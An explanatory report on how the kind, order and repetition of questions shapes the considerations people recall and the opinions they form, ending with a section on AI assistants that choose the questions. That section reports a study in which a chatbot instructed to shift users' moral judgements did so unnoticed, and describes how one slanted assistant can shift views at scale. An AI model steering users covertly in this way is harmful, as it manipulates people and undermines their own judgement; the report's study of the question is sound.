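The more thoughts Omar recalls on his own, the closer he gets to the side his store favours, but the neighbour's questions reverse this effect. If he answers the neighbour from a single thought, he still has a fair chance of recalling something favourable and supporting the plan. After a long conversation, he is much less likely to support it.

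His answers also become steadier. With the neighbour's questions, two of his answers would agree about 51 percent of the time if each came from one draw, and about 86 percent of the time if each came from 99. When they agreed after 99 draws, they would nearly always give the opposite of the answer his whole store supports. Someone who judged the conversation by Omar's consistency would therefore think it had succeeded.

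A formula separates the two kinds of error. Suppose Omar's answer is the share of his draws that favour the plan, and we want to know how far it falls from the true share in his store. Averaged over many conversations, the squared error is:

Expected squared error = (S − p)² + p(1 − p)/n

S is the share of the store in favour (0.6), p is the chance that a draw is favourable (3/7), and n is the number of draws. The first term is the slant squared, which stays at 0.029 however long the conversation lasts. The second is the noise, which shrinks from 0.245 after one draw to 0.031 after eight and 0.027 after nine. From the ninth draw on, slant is the larger part of the error. Even endless questioning by the neighbour would give Omar a slightly worse picture of his own views than nine draws without the slant.

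In the example, Omar can draw the same consideration twice. If he had to name a new one each time, he would eventually name all ten and the slant would disappear, but only slowly. On average, 43 percent of the considerations he had named would be in favour after one, about 48 percent after five, and 60 percent after all ten. So asking "What else?" and refusing repeats helps. But people hold far more than ten considerations on a complicated decision, and neither Omar nor his neighbour can tell when he has reached the last one.

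### When people had to stop and think

The 1987 pilot study tested whether more recall makes answers more reliable. Zaller and Feldman expected answers given after the stop-and-think probes to reflect people's underlying considerations better than answers given in the normal way.

They first looked at how well a person's general outlook predicted the answers on jobs, services and help for Black Americans. They measured outlook with questions about individualism and equality and by how liberal or conservative people called themselves. Among the 40 percent of respondents who knew most about politics, outlook predicted answers twice as strongly in the stop-and-think group (a coefficient of 1.24 compared with 0.62). The difference was in the expected direction on all three issues but statistically significant on only one, so the researchers combined the issues to get a clearer result. Among the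 40 percent who knew least, the coefficient was lower in the stop-and-think group (0.65 compared with 0.89), but chance could easily explain that difference.

The other test compared people's answers in May with their answers in June. If thinking first reduces noise, the answers should be more closely correlated in the stop-and-think group. The table shows the average correlation across the three issues.

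| Political knowledge | Answered normally | Stopped to think first |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Middling | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| High | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The correlation was lower after stop-and-think probes in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception was the question on help for Black Americans among the best-informed respondents, where it rose from 0.70 to 0.86. Each correlation is based on only 29 to 62 people, but there is no sign of the general improvement that the theory implied. Zaller and Feldman write that the data "completely fail to support" it.

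### A flaw in the comparison

The two groups differed in their answer options as well as in how hard they had to think. Only people who answered normally were offered the option of saying they had no interest in the issue. Among the least informed, an average of 38 percent of those who answered normally gave no opinion, compared with 4 percent of the stop-and-think group. Among the best-informed fifth, the figures were 16 and 3 percent.

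A change in who answers could lower the correlations even if the probes had no effect on anyone's thinking. Suppose that out of every 100 poorly informed people, 62 have some view of an issue and would repeat their answer 80 percent of the time, while 34 have almost no view and would repeat theirs half the time. If the 34 drop out, the 62 give the same answer twice 80 percent of the time. If the 34 stay and pick a side, the figure for all 96 falls to about 69 percent. Answers would then seem less stable after extra thought only because they came from a different set of people.

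The flaw may also explain an odd result in the first test. Among people who answered normally, general outlook predicted the answers of the least informed better than those of the best informed (0.89 compared with 0.62), even though knowing about politics usually helps people connect their outlook with particular policies. The result is less surprising if many of the least informed had already left the comparison.

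Zaller and Feldman trust the gain among well-informed people more than the losses among the rest, because the flaw should have made the gain harder to find but could have created the losses. They don't dismiss the losses entirely, since the psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues had found that explaining one's reasons can bring an unrepresentative set of them to mind. Their verdict that the prediction was "not confirmed" is fair, since one test succeeded for some people, the other failed, and the flaw makes both inconclusive.

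Even the gain has another possible explanation under Zaller and Feldman's own theory. They cite Michael Milburn, who asked people to say everything that came to mind when they thought of a liberal or a conservative. People who already leaned one way then gave more ideologically consistent answers to later questions. Vincent Price found that merely asking people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative had a similar effect. The stop-and-think probes on jobs touched on much the same ideas of equality and individualism that the researchers used to measure outlook. The correlation with outlook would therefore rise whether the probes gave well-informed people a fuller sample of their considerations or simply a more ideological one.

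To separate the two, a researcher would need a measure of the store of considerations that doesn't come from the same prompts. For example, people could list their considerations over several weeks, and the researcher could check whether their answers after a long discussion were closer to the balance of the whole list than their immediate answers.

### Several questions in one sitting

Prompting people to think may also fail because one line of thought can keep others from coming to mind. This would explain why conflict across the two interviews helped predict a changed answer, while conflict within one interview hardly did. Zaller and Feldman suggest that once the schoolteacher began to see the question as being about either bloated government or a crisis in education, it was hard to see it the other way.

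They add in a note that instability may therefore come more from how people interpret the question than from the memory search that follows. If so, further questions in the same sitting would mostly bring up more considerations that fit the first interpretation. People who changed sides and then defended each answer could have produced the link with conflict across interviews, but that doesn't explain why conflict within an interview predicted so little.

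The considerations that come to mind in one sitting are therefore probably not independent draws. Statisticians have a standard formula for such cases:

Number of independent draws that n related draws are worth = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between any two draws in the same sitting. Nobody has measured it for conversations like Nadia's, but suppose it is 0.2. Nine considerations in one sitting are then worth about 3.5 independent ones, and thirty are worth about 4.4. No conversation, however long, would be worth more than five. If Nadia gave three considerations on each of three days, with no correlation between days, the nine would be worth about 6.4.

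Asking on separate days also reduces some kinds of slant. A phone call with her mother slants everything Nadia recalls on Sunday evening, and further questions that evening won't correct it. But on Monday a tedious meeting slants her thoughts the other way. Over enough days, these influences act as noise and partly cancel out. An influence that is present in every conversation doesn't cancel out. If the same careers counsellor asks Nadia about pay every Tuesday, each week's sample will be slanted the same way.

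### Averaging a person's own estimates

Psychologists have tested something similar with factual questions, where they can check the answers. Averaging many people's guesses usually gives a better estimate than a single guess, and they have asked whether one person can get some of the same benefit by averaging two of their own guesses.

Edward Vul and Harold Pashler did this with general knowledge questions in 2008. Herzog and Hertwig (2014) report that a delay between the two guesses made their errors more independent and increased the benefit of averaging them, probably because people had partly forgotten the first guess and the knowledge behind it, and so were freer to think of something else. The sampling theory predicts this. If Nadia reconsiders the job two minutes after answering, she can still easily recall much of what she just said.

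Besides waiting, a questioner can get a different sample by changing the instructions. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (2009), Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students in Basel to guess the dates of 40 historical events. Then, without warning, they asked the students to guess again. Half just made a second estimate. The researchers told the others to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and use those reasons to make a new one.

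Averaging two guesses helps most when one is too high and the other too low. If the right answer is 100 and a person guesses 110 and 120, the average is 115, which is no better than picking one of the guesses at random. If the guesses are 110 and 80, the average is 95, which is closer than either. In the experiment, the more often the two guesses fell on opposite sides of the right answer, the more averaging helped.

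| What the first guess was averaged with | Guesses on opposite sides of the true date | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| A plain second guess | 7.9% | 0.3 percentage points |
| A guess made after looking for mistakes | 13.6% | 4.1 percentage points |
| Another student's guess | 17.6% | 7.1 percentage points |

Herzog and Hertwig explain the tiny gain from a plain second guess by assuming that people who get the same question twice draw on roughly the same knowledge. The systematic error, or slant, therefore stays the same, and only the random error, or noise, varies. Looking for mistakes is meant to bring different knowledge to mind, but about a quarter of the students who did it ended up with a less accurate average.

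Critics who re-examined the data doubted that the special instructions had done much. The researchers had taken each student's median gain over the 40 dates. A student who gave the same date twice for more than half of the events would therefore have a median gain of zero, no matter how much the other second guesses helped. People who simply guess again are especially likely to repeat themselves. The critics found that the difference between the two groups disappeared on measures that didn't depend on how often people repeated a date. In their reply, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) listed studies that had found gains from averaging a person's own estimates. Both sides accept that these gains exist but disagree about whether people need a special technique to get them.

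Repeatedly asking the same person has limited benefit. Using much larger data sets, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, found that the average of many estimates from one person was hardly ever better than the average of two estimates from different people. They also found that it was better to leave some nights of sleep between estimates. *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise* fits the curve a/t + b to the squared error of the average, where t is the number of estimates. The a/t term shrinks as people make more estimates, and b is the bias that remains. The curve has the same form as the formula for Omar, with b in place of the squared slant.

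These experiments support spreading questions over several days, but they don't measure how much it would help Nadia. If everything a student remembers about a historical period is wrong, even a perfectly representative sample of his beliefs will give the wrong date for an event. Nadia's answer only has to represent her own store, so a limited or one-sided store doesn't make it wrong in the same way. Averaging might therefore work better for opinions than for dates. However, unlike the date of a battle, her store can change between Monday and the following Sunday.

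Nadia would also have to combine her answers herself. In the experiments, the researchers combined the guesses, but a person who thinks about a decision on five evenings will probably go with how she feels on the fifth. To get the benefit, Nadia would have to write down her answer and reasons each time and reread them all before deciding.

### Opinions that harden through repetition

Repeated questioning may change the views it is meant to sample. People who state an opinion several times may come to state it more strongly, even if they have learned nothing new.

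Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992), in *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity*, tested the effect of repeated questioning with 150 students and fifteen issues, such as abortion rights and capital punishment. On a first questionnaire, each issue appeared either not at all, once, three times or five times. Half of the students rated the issues on a nine-point scale, while the others chose between two words, such as "good" and "bad". Everyone then placed their opinions on a 29-point scale from "oppose" to "support".

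Students who had chosen between two words gave more extreme ratings on the issues they had been asked about more often. Students who had used the nine-point scale didn't, perhaps because they remembered roughly where they had placed themselves on it. The difference between the two groups narrowly missed statistical significance. The two-word format may also have forced neutral students to pick a side, which they then stuck to.

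The researchers therefore had 61 other students say aloud, in their own words, how they felt about each issue, and told them that it was fine to have no strong feeling. The students later rated the issues on a scale whose ends were 14 points from the middle. Their ratings averaged 8.0 points from the middle for issues they hadn't discussed and 9.1 for issues they had discussed five times. The spoken answers also seemed to become more extreme and less detailed with repetition, although these trends were weaker. The coders could sometimes tell from remarks such as "As I already said" that a student was repeating an answer, so they may not have judged the answers entirely independently.

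Downing and colleagues suggest that people practise a short version of their answer and drop the qualifications. To see whether this could happen when no opinion was involved, they showed 55 students Chinese characters in shades between red and blue, and had them name the colours. When the students later tried to remember the colours, they gave redder or bluer answers for the characters they had seen more often. The students had no position to defend, so the result suggests that practice alone can make a judgement more extreme. The researchers warn that the comparison with opinions is limited, because a character has a colour to learn, whereas a person giving an opinion is repeating an inner response.

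Thinking without speaking may have a similar effect. The psychologist Abraham Tesser and his colleagues found that people who had time to think about a likeable or dislikeable partner in an experiment developed more extreme feelings about him than people whom the researchers distracted. In another of Tesser's experiments, the longer people thought, the more likely their attitudes were to become extreme.

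It is less clear that the opinions themselves change. Norris (2011), in *Real or Artifact*, considers whether people misread an unclear answer scale and use it to show how confident they are. A student who has said five times that she opposes the death penalty may feel surer of her answer and mark a more extreme point, even though she opposes it no more strongly than before. Downing and colleagues had no evidence on how long the effect lasts, but suspected it would fade.

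But in either version, repeated questioning can make Nadia's answers steadier while shrinking the sample of thoughts behind them. Suppose she tells a friend that she will probably take the job but worries about her parents. By the fifth time someone asks, she just says that she'll take it. She may feel more certain, but the practised answer now comes to mind so easily that the worries she has stopped mentioning may no longer occur to her.

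If further questions are enlarging the sample, Nadia should keep mentioning new considerations, including some that count against her current view. If she is only rehearsing, her reasons should become fewer and more familiar while her conclusion stays the same. Asking her to rate how keen she is on a nine-point scale, instead of asking whether she will go, might harden her view less, although the evidence is one experiment with a borderline result. Asking her again after a few weeks without questions would be a better test, since she would have had time to forget her usual answer.

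## How the kind and order of questions skew recall

Omar's neighbour slanted his thoughts by asking only about deliveries, parking and bus fares. A fairer questioner would ask about both sides of the plan in neutral words. But a question also sets a task, such as giving reasons, listing one side before the other, or thinking of ten examples, and the task can affect which considerations come to mind.

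Nadia's job offer can illustrate all three tasks. Her five reasons have the same values as before (salary +3, boredom +2, language +1, parents and partner −3 each), which average 0.

### Asking for reasons

Timothy Wilson of the University of Virginia argued that asking people why they feel a certain way can change how they feel. People often don't know exactly why they like something, so they give reasons that come to mind easily, sound plausible and are easy to put into words. Someone who likes a Monet might only be able to say that the colours are a bit dull and haystacks are boring, and might then decide that she doesn't like it much after all.

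Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, tested this with 49 students and five strawberry jams. According to JoVE, a publisher of science videos, the jams came from different parts of a ranking of 45 by trained tasters for the magazine *Consumer Reports*. Some students analysed why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, and others didn't. According to Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis*, the correlation with the trained tasters' ratings was 0.55 for students who simply tasted the jams and 0.11 for those who analysed their reasons.

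In a second study, 243 students chose courses for the following term, and the researchers compared their choices with the ratings of students who had already taken the courses. Students who analysed their reasons agreed less with those ratings than students who just chose, and so did students who evaluated every feature of every course. Wilson and Schooler think that giving reasons made people focus on the wrong features, while evaluating every feature made their judgements more moderate, so that the courses seemed more alike. The result for the students who evaluated every feature suggests that a complete list of considerations does not always produce the best decision.

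But a student who prefers the jam that experts like least hasn't made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, accepted this objection and tested instead whether people stayed happy with what they chose. They showed 43 women at the university five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". About half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others answered questions about their studies and career plans. All of them rated the posters and then, unobserved, chose one to take home. A researcher telephoned them an average of 25 days later to ask whether they had hung it up, whether they planned to keep it, and how much they liked it.

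| | Answered unrelated questions | Gave reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of art posters (1–9) | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Average rating of humorous posters (1–9) | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Chose an art poster | 95% | 64% |
| Later satisfaction (standard deviations from average) | +0.26 | −0.26 |

The women who gave reasons found about twice as many things to like as to dislike about the humorous posters (1.95 compared with 0.92 per poster), yet the other group's ratings suggest that such women don't normally care for them. Apparently it is easier to say what is good about a poster of a funny cat than about a Monet. The attitude implied by each woman's reasons also matched her ratings very closely, with an average correlation of 0.93. Wilson and colleagues call the result a "biased sample of reasons", which is slant in this report's terms. When asked for reasons, the women drew on whatever they could put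 into words and neglected the rest of what they felt.

They suggest that the reasons then faded over the following weeks and the women's usual taste returned, leaving some of them with a poster they didn't much like. This fits with the finding that the women who gave reasons liked their posters as much as the others did when they chose them. On this account, women who gave reasons and still chose an art poster should have stayed happy with it, but they too were less satisfied than the women in the other group who chose art (−0.10 compared with +0.23). These groups are small, and the women's own choices determined who was in them, so the comparison is weak evidence. Giving reasons might also spoil a choice in some other way, for instance by making people more critical of it.

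Suppose Nadia has visited the foreign office and felt at home there, though she can't say why. If this feeling counts as +3, her six considerations average 0.5, a slight preference for going. A counsellor then asks for her reasons on both sides, without suggesting anything. She lists the salary, the boredom, the language, her parents and her partner. These average 0, so her preference disappears. If she turns down the job, the feeling may come back a month later.

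#### When reasons do no harm

Like framing, a request for reasons should matter less to people whose considerations all agree. In an earlier study by Wilson and two colleagues, people who knew little about politics changed their attitudes after analysing their reasons, while knowledgeable people didn't. The poster study found a similar pattern. Among women who had taken fewer art courses, those who answered unrelated questions rated the humorous posters 3.6 on average, and those who gave reasons rated them 6.1. Among women who had taken more courses, the averages were 4.2 and 5.0. But only 35 women reported how many courses they had taken, and the difference between the two levels of knowledge was not clearly statistically significant.

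Some preferences are also easy to explain. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a can opener, which people probably like for much the same reasons they would state. Stated reasons change a feeling only if they conflict with it. Someone who says they like a painting because of its colours will go on liking it, even if the colours are not the real reason.

Murray Millar and Abraham Tesser found another limit in 1986. They had people rate some puzzles after thinking about either how the puzzles made them feel or why they felt that way. Some people then played with the puzzles for fun, while others expected a test and could use them to practise. Ratings made after thinking about feelings better predicted what people did for fun, and ratings made after thinking about reasons better predicted what they did to prepare for the test. So whether asking people for reasons misleads them depends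 on whether their later behaviour is driven by feelings or by practical reasons. Nadia's stated reasons may be a good guide if she needs the salary to pay off a debt, but a worse one if what matters is whether she enjoys her days there.

Wilson and colleagues suggest that longer reflection might do less harm than a few minutes with a questionnaire, but they report that in another of their studies, analysing reasons on four separate occasions changed attitudes about as much as doing so once. Spreading the questions over several days may therefore not help if every question asks for reasons.

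The jam and poster studies were small, and neither appears to have had a large preregistered replication, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data. Related work gives the idea some support. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis concluded in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation* that too much thought makes preferences less consistent. In 2000, John McMackin and Paul Slovic found that giving reasons made people worse at judging the appeal of advertisements, an intuitive task, but better at an analytical task. This fits Millar and Tesser's result and suggests that asking for reasons is not always harmful.

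### Asking about one side first

The counsellor could instead ask Nadia for the benefits of the job and then for the drawbacks. **Query theory**, which Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed in 2007, implies that the order matters, even though most people would call these questions balanced. According to the theory, people decide what something is worth by asking themselves a series of questions, or queries, and answering them from memory one at a time. Answering the first makes it harder to recall material for the next, so the first query brings more to mind than it would have if it had come second.

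Johnson and colleagues used query theory to explain why people value a thing more when they own it. Researchers give some people a mug and ask how much money they would want for it. They offer other people a choice between the same mug and various sums of money. The owners typically want at least twice as much as the others think the mug is worth. The usual explanation is that people dislike losing things. According to query theory, owners first ask themselves why they should keep the mug, while the others first ask why they should take the money. The thoughts people wrote down differed in this way and predicted the prices they gave.

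People could have come up with those thoughts to justify a price they already had in mind, so the researchers also controlled the order in which people listed their reasons. The gap in price disappeared when owners had to start with reasons for giving up the mug and choosers with reasons for having it. Changing only the order also produced a similar gap among people who didn't own a mug. Because the researchers set the order, these results can't be explained by people justifying a price they had already chosen.

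Elke Weber and colleagues reported a similar experiment on patience the same year. People demand more to delay a gift certificate they could have today than they will give up to get a later one sooner. Those asked to delay think first about the advantages of having it now, while those offered an earlier certificate think first about the advantages of waiting. When the researchers had people list their reasons in the opposite order, the difference in amounts disappeared too.

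To measure the order of people's thoughts, Weber and colleagues used a score that, applied to Nadia's decision, would be:

Order score = 2 × (median position of costs − median position of benefits) / total number of thoughts

The score is +1 if every benefit comes before every cost, and −1 if every cost comes first. Suppose Nadia recalls one fewer item for whichever side she considers second.

| What the counsellor asks for first | What Nadia recalls, in order | Order score | Answer |
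|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Salary, boredom, language, parents | +1 | 0.75 |
| Costs | Parents, partner, salary, boredom | −1 | −0.25 |

Nadia recalls four of her five reasons either way, and both lists include reasons for going and for staying. Yet one list leaves her leaning towards going and the other towards staying. Someone reading either list would have no obvious sign that a reason was missing.

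#### Why the second list is shorter

Memory research gives some reason to expect this kind of loss. In a 1994 experiment, Michael Anderson, Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork had people learn words in categories, such as fruit, and then practise recalling some of the words from some of the categories. On a later test, people remembered about 38 percent of the unpractised words from the practised categories, compared with about 49 percent of words from the unpractised categories. Recalling "orange" had apparently made "banana" harder to recall. Psychologists call this retrieval-induced forgetting, and *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval* (Murayama, Miyatsu and colleagues, 2014) is a meta-analysis of research on it. Psychologists disagree about whether the mind suppresses the competing words or the practised words block them.

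This is compatible with the carryover effects described earlier, in which one thought makes related thoughts easier to recall, because the same thought can help some memories and hinder others. Thinking about the salary might remind Nadia that she could afford a better flat, while making it harder for her to think of her partner. Both effects favour whichever side she considers first.

Listing fruit is very different from making a decision about one's parents, and Nadia's second list could be shorter for simpler reasons than suppressed memories. Schwarz and Bohner point out that people stop searching their memories once they have enough to form a judgement they feel sure of. Nadia may have half made up her mind before she starts listing drawbacks, and so put less effort into them. She may also assume that the counsellor asked about benefits first because they matter most. The mug and gift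 certificate experiments show that order can change a judgement, but they are weaker evidence that suppressed memories are the cause.

The best way to correct the slant depends on its cause. If the first list blocks the second, a break between them might help. In 2001, Malcolm MacLeod and Neil Macrae found that retrieval-induced forgetting disappeared when 24 hours passed between the practice and the test, although later studies have found longer-lasting effects. If Nadia takes the order as a hint, a break won't help much, but the counsellor could tell her that a coin toss decided the order.

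Either way, the counsellor could ask for benefits first one week and costs first the next. Averaging Nadia's two answers would give 0.25, which is still too high. Combining the two lists works better here because each order loses a different item, so together they contain all five of her reasons and the average returns to 0. If she forgot the same cost both times, neither method would recover it.

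Renaming something can also change the order in which people think of things, even if nobody asks them for a list. In 2010, David Hardisty, Johnson and Weber had 898 Americans choose between products that were identical except that one included a charge for its carbon emissions. Calling the charge a "tax" instead of an "offset" made Republicans and independents less willing to choose that product, but didn't affect Democrats. The researchers proposed that the word "tax" led some people to think of objections first. Someone who tests a neutral-sounding question only on people with one set of political views could therefore miss its effect on others.

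### Asking for a long list

If Nadia seems too enthusiastic, the counsellor might ask her for ten drawbacks of the job. According to the sampling theory, only the content of her list should matter. But she may find the first few drawbacks easily and then get stuck. If she takes this as a sign that there isn't much wrong with the job, the request could make her keener to go.

The idea grew out of the availability heuristic. In 1973, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman suggested that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one of their experiments, people heard the names of 19 famous men and 20 less famous women, and wrongly thought that there were more men. But people also recalled about 50 percent more of the famous names than of the less famous ones, so they may have judged by how many names they recalled rather than by how easily they recalled them.

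Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1990), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, tried to separate the effect of what people recall from the effect of how easily they recall it. They asked German students to describe either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively, or unassertively, and then to rate their own assertiveness. In earlier tests, most students had easily thought of eight or nine examples but struggled to find more than ten. If the ratings depend on what people recall, describing twelve examples of assertive behaviour should make them feel more assertive than describing six.

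In a third experiment, the students listened to meditation music while they wrote. The researchers told some that it helped people remember assertive behaviour, and others that it helped people remember unassertive behaviour. Some students could therefore attribute how easy or hard the task felt to the music. The table gives the average ratings, with higher numbers meaning greater assertiveness. The first experiment used a ten-point scale, and the others used nine-point scales.

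| Experiment | 6 assertive | 12 assertive | 6 unassertive | 12 unassertive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 students | 6.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| 158 students | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| 78 students: music couldn't explain the ease or difficulty | 5.6 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| 78 students: music could explain it | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 4.0 |

In the first three rows, students who described twelve examples of assertive behaviour rated themselves as less assertive than those who described six. When the examples were of unassertive behaviour, students who described twelve rated themselves as more assertive. The pattern reversed in the last row. Schwarz and colleagues concluded that people treat the ease of recall as information about themselves, unless they have another explanation for it.

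Students do not seem to have run out of good examples and padded the longer lists with weak ones. Two judges rated the last two examples on a random selection of lists from the second experiment, and those on the longer lists were, if anything, clearer cases than those on the shorter ones.

#### The replication record

These experiments inspired a large literature. In *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) combined 582 results from 142 papers and found a medium-sized effect. It shrank by up to a third when they allowed for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successful experiments over failed ones.

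Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that this correction was far too small. The blog's owner, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, is a severe critic of research in his field, but he gives specific reasons. Seven tiny data points, together covering fewer than 100 people, strongly influenced the estimate, and six of them came from a single unpublished dissertation on children. When Schimmack gave larger studies more weight, the corrected effect was practically zero. Of the 128 published tests he collected, 83 percent had significant results, but he estimated with a model that the figure would have been only about 8 percent if researchers had published every test.

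Large replications provide stronger evidence, because they don't depend on a choice between statistical corrections. *Moderation of Classic Social Psychological Effects by Demographics* (Yeager, Krosnick and colleagues, 2019) included a version of the assertiveness experiment with 1,325 American adults, which found no significant effect, according to Replication Index. If the true effect had been 0.4 standard deviations, the medium size that earlier work suggested, a study with that many participants would almost certainly have detected it.

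Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021), in *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context*, also failed to reproduce the original finding, with 661 participants. Across most of their experiments, recalling more felt harder, but there was no evidence that it changed people's ratings of their assertiveness or of their confidence as eyewitnesses. Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm, in *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning*, changed how easy recall felt in two preregistered experiments with 392 people, but found no evidence that this changed how much people liked what they were judging. So the replications can't have failed just because the task wasn't hard enough.

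The effect could still exist for some judgements. People have known themselves for years, so one afternoon's difficulty in remembering examples may not change how assertive they think they are. Schimmack identifies a few studies with stronger results, including some in which people judged how expensive a shop was or how well they remembered an event, and suggests that people may have less settled information about such things. Nadia has never lived abroad, so her decision is more like those cases. But nobody has confirmed the exceptions in large preregistered studies. Schwarz and Bohner also expect people to rely on how easy or difficult recall feels mainly when they aren't very motivated, and Nadia is very motivated.

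The counsellor's request can affect Nadia even if the feeling of difficulty doesn't. Suppose she lists her parents, her partner and eight minor drawbacks worth −1 each, such as having to open a new bank account. If she also has the three benefits in mind, the average falls from 0 to about −0.6, so the list makes her less favourable to the job. But if she has only the drawbacks in mind, the average rises from −3 to −1.4, because the trivial ones dilute the serious ones. Schwarz and colleagues found no such padding with trivial examples in their students' memories of assertiveness, but it seems likely when someone needs ten objections and has only two strong ones. The counsellor could then ask her to cross out any drawback that wouldn't affect her decision, which would leave her parents and her partner.

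## What happens when an assistant chooses the questions

An AI assistant that helps Nadia think about the job abroad follows a **question agenda**, meaning which aspects of the decision it asks about, in what order and how often. Its designers may write the agenda in advance, or its language model may produce one turn by turn. Even if Nadia answers honestly and the assistant never gives an opinion, people can reasonably disagree about whether the view she ends up with is entirely her own.

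### Whose view it is

According to one position, if people build opinions from the considerations that come to mind, an assistant that selects those considerations helps to form the opinions. Similarly, a film editor can produce a misleading portrait of someone using only that person's own words. Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel (2026) write in *Why This and Not That?* that an agent's choices about what to ask determine which aspects of a person's situation receive attention. Users might well choose differently. Those who could pick the next topic themselves chose the one their agent would have chosen only 45 percent of the time.

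This position gives Nadia's opinion too many co-authors. Monday's tedious meeting and Sunday's phone call also affected what came to mind, and nobody would call them co-authors. A defender could reply that someone designed the assistant to take her through the decision, whereas the phone call had no such purpose.

Others would say the view is Nadia's because every answer is hers. She decides what her parents' age means to her, and she can dismiss a question or raise something the assistant never mentioned. In *Thinking Is Not Writing*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) take this position on MAIKE, a chatbot that asks secondary-school students questions about their essays but doesn't write any of them. The student remains responsible for deciding whether an issue matters, what to think about it, and what goes into the essay.

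This resembles Zaller and Feldman's defence of unstable opinions and sets the same low standard, since Nadia could meet it with opposite views after being asked different questions. MAIKE also shows how much selection can lie behind a single question. The system diagnoses weaknesses in an essay, generates eight questions about them, and picks one to start the conversation, but never shows students the diagnosis.

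On a third view, some influence on salience is unavoidable, so what matters is its direction and whether the user can see it. Any opening question makes some considerations easier to recall than others. If the assistant asks nothing, the last phone call will have the same effect. People don't necessarily think broadly when they reflect alone, either. In *Reflection Before Action*, Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025) coded what 40 people wrote about decisions such as whether to have children. The reflections varied widely in how many kinds of thought they included and how far they developed them, and people thought their own were broader and deeper than the coding indicated. On this view, an assistant that steers Nadia towards something she has neglected, and tells her it is doing so, may be better than one that leaves her alone.

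That requires some standard for what she has neglected, and users may not notice steering unless someone points it out. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with two chatbots, one of which the researchers had instructed to shift people's judgements. That chatbot did shift them, and the effects grew over the next two weeks, while the other had no effect. People rated the two as equally likable and convincing, and didn't realise that one was trying to persuade them. If people can miss deliberate persuasion, they can probably miss a chatbot's habit of asking about pay.

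The three positions conflict less than they seem to. The assistant's questions can be one cause of Nadia's view, and the view can still be hers to defend or give up. The remaining dispute is over how much the questions matter compared with everything else on her mind, and experiments can measure that.

### How an assistant differs from a survey

A questionnaire is usually the same for everyone, but an assistant can adapt each question to the last answer. This can turn a chance early lead for one topic into a large one. Suppose Nadia has mentioned one thought about work and one about family, and the assistant picks each topic with a probability equal to its share of the conversation so far. If it asks about work and she answers, work makes up two-thirds of the conversation and is twice as likely as family to come up next. Over ten questions, there is a 55 percent chance that at least eight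 will be about the same topic. If the assistant chose the topic by coin toss each time, the chance would be 11 percent.

Nobody in this example wants either topic to dominate, and every question is a natural response to what Nadia has said. Designers could also make the assistant adapt in the opposite direction, by always asking about the topic that had come up less. The ten questions would then split five and five.

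Adaptation also has advantages. An assistant can explain a vague question, which should remove some of the error that Achen blamed for unstable answers. It can also give people a chance to think again. *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025) compared four kinds of follow-up question and found that some participants reconsidered their earlier answers during the conversation.

Asking Nadia on separate days should give more independent samples of her considerations, but an assistant that remembers the last session may undo some of that benefit. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) examined a four-day programme in which a chatbot helped people reflect on their careers. In the second, third and fourth activities, 75 percent of the chatbot's opening messages recapped what the person had decided before. Such a recap is convenient, but Nadia would begin Tuesday's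 session with Monday's conclusion already in mind.

The largest difference may be scale. Suppose 1,000 careers counsellors each have a slant that raises or lowers their clients' enthusiasm for a job, typically by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. If the slants are unrelated and average zero, they will largely cancel out, and average enthusiasm across all the clients will typically shift by only about 0.3 points. If one assistant with a 10-point slant advises everyone, the average shifts by the full 10 points, even though each client is no worse off than with a typical counsellor.

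### An agent that steers towards neglected thoughts

ReflectiMate, an agent from Delft University of Technology, has an agenda its designers can state exactly. Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Reflecti-Mate* with 128 people facing a major decision, such as whether to move abroad, buy a home or have a child. Participants first wrote down their thoughts alone until they had nothing to add. They then talked to either ReflectiMate or a comparison agent for at least ten turns. Neither agent gave advice.

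ReflectiMate sorts a person's thoughts into three main categories. Internal thoughts concern feelings and personal values. External thoughts concern facts, practical constraints and other people. Experiential thoughts draw on the past, including other people's experiences. Within each category, the agent counts the main thoughts, which it calls breadth, and the explanations or details that the person has attached to them. It adds these to get a score for how much attention the category has received:

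Coverage score = number of main thoughts + number of elaborations

The average depth is the score divided by the number of main thoughts. Nadia's scores might look like this, with the number of elaborations in brackets.

| Category | What Nadia has written | Breadth | Coverage score | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Boredom (1), wish to learn the language (0) | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| External | Salary (2), parents' age (1), partner's job (0) | 3 | 6 | 2 |
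| Experiential | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

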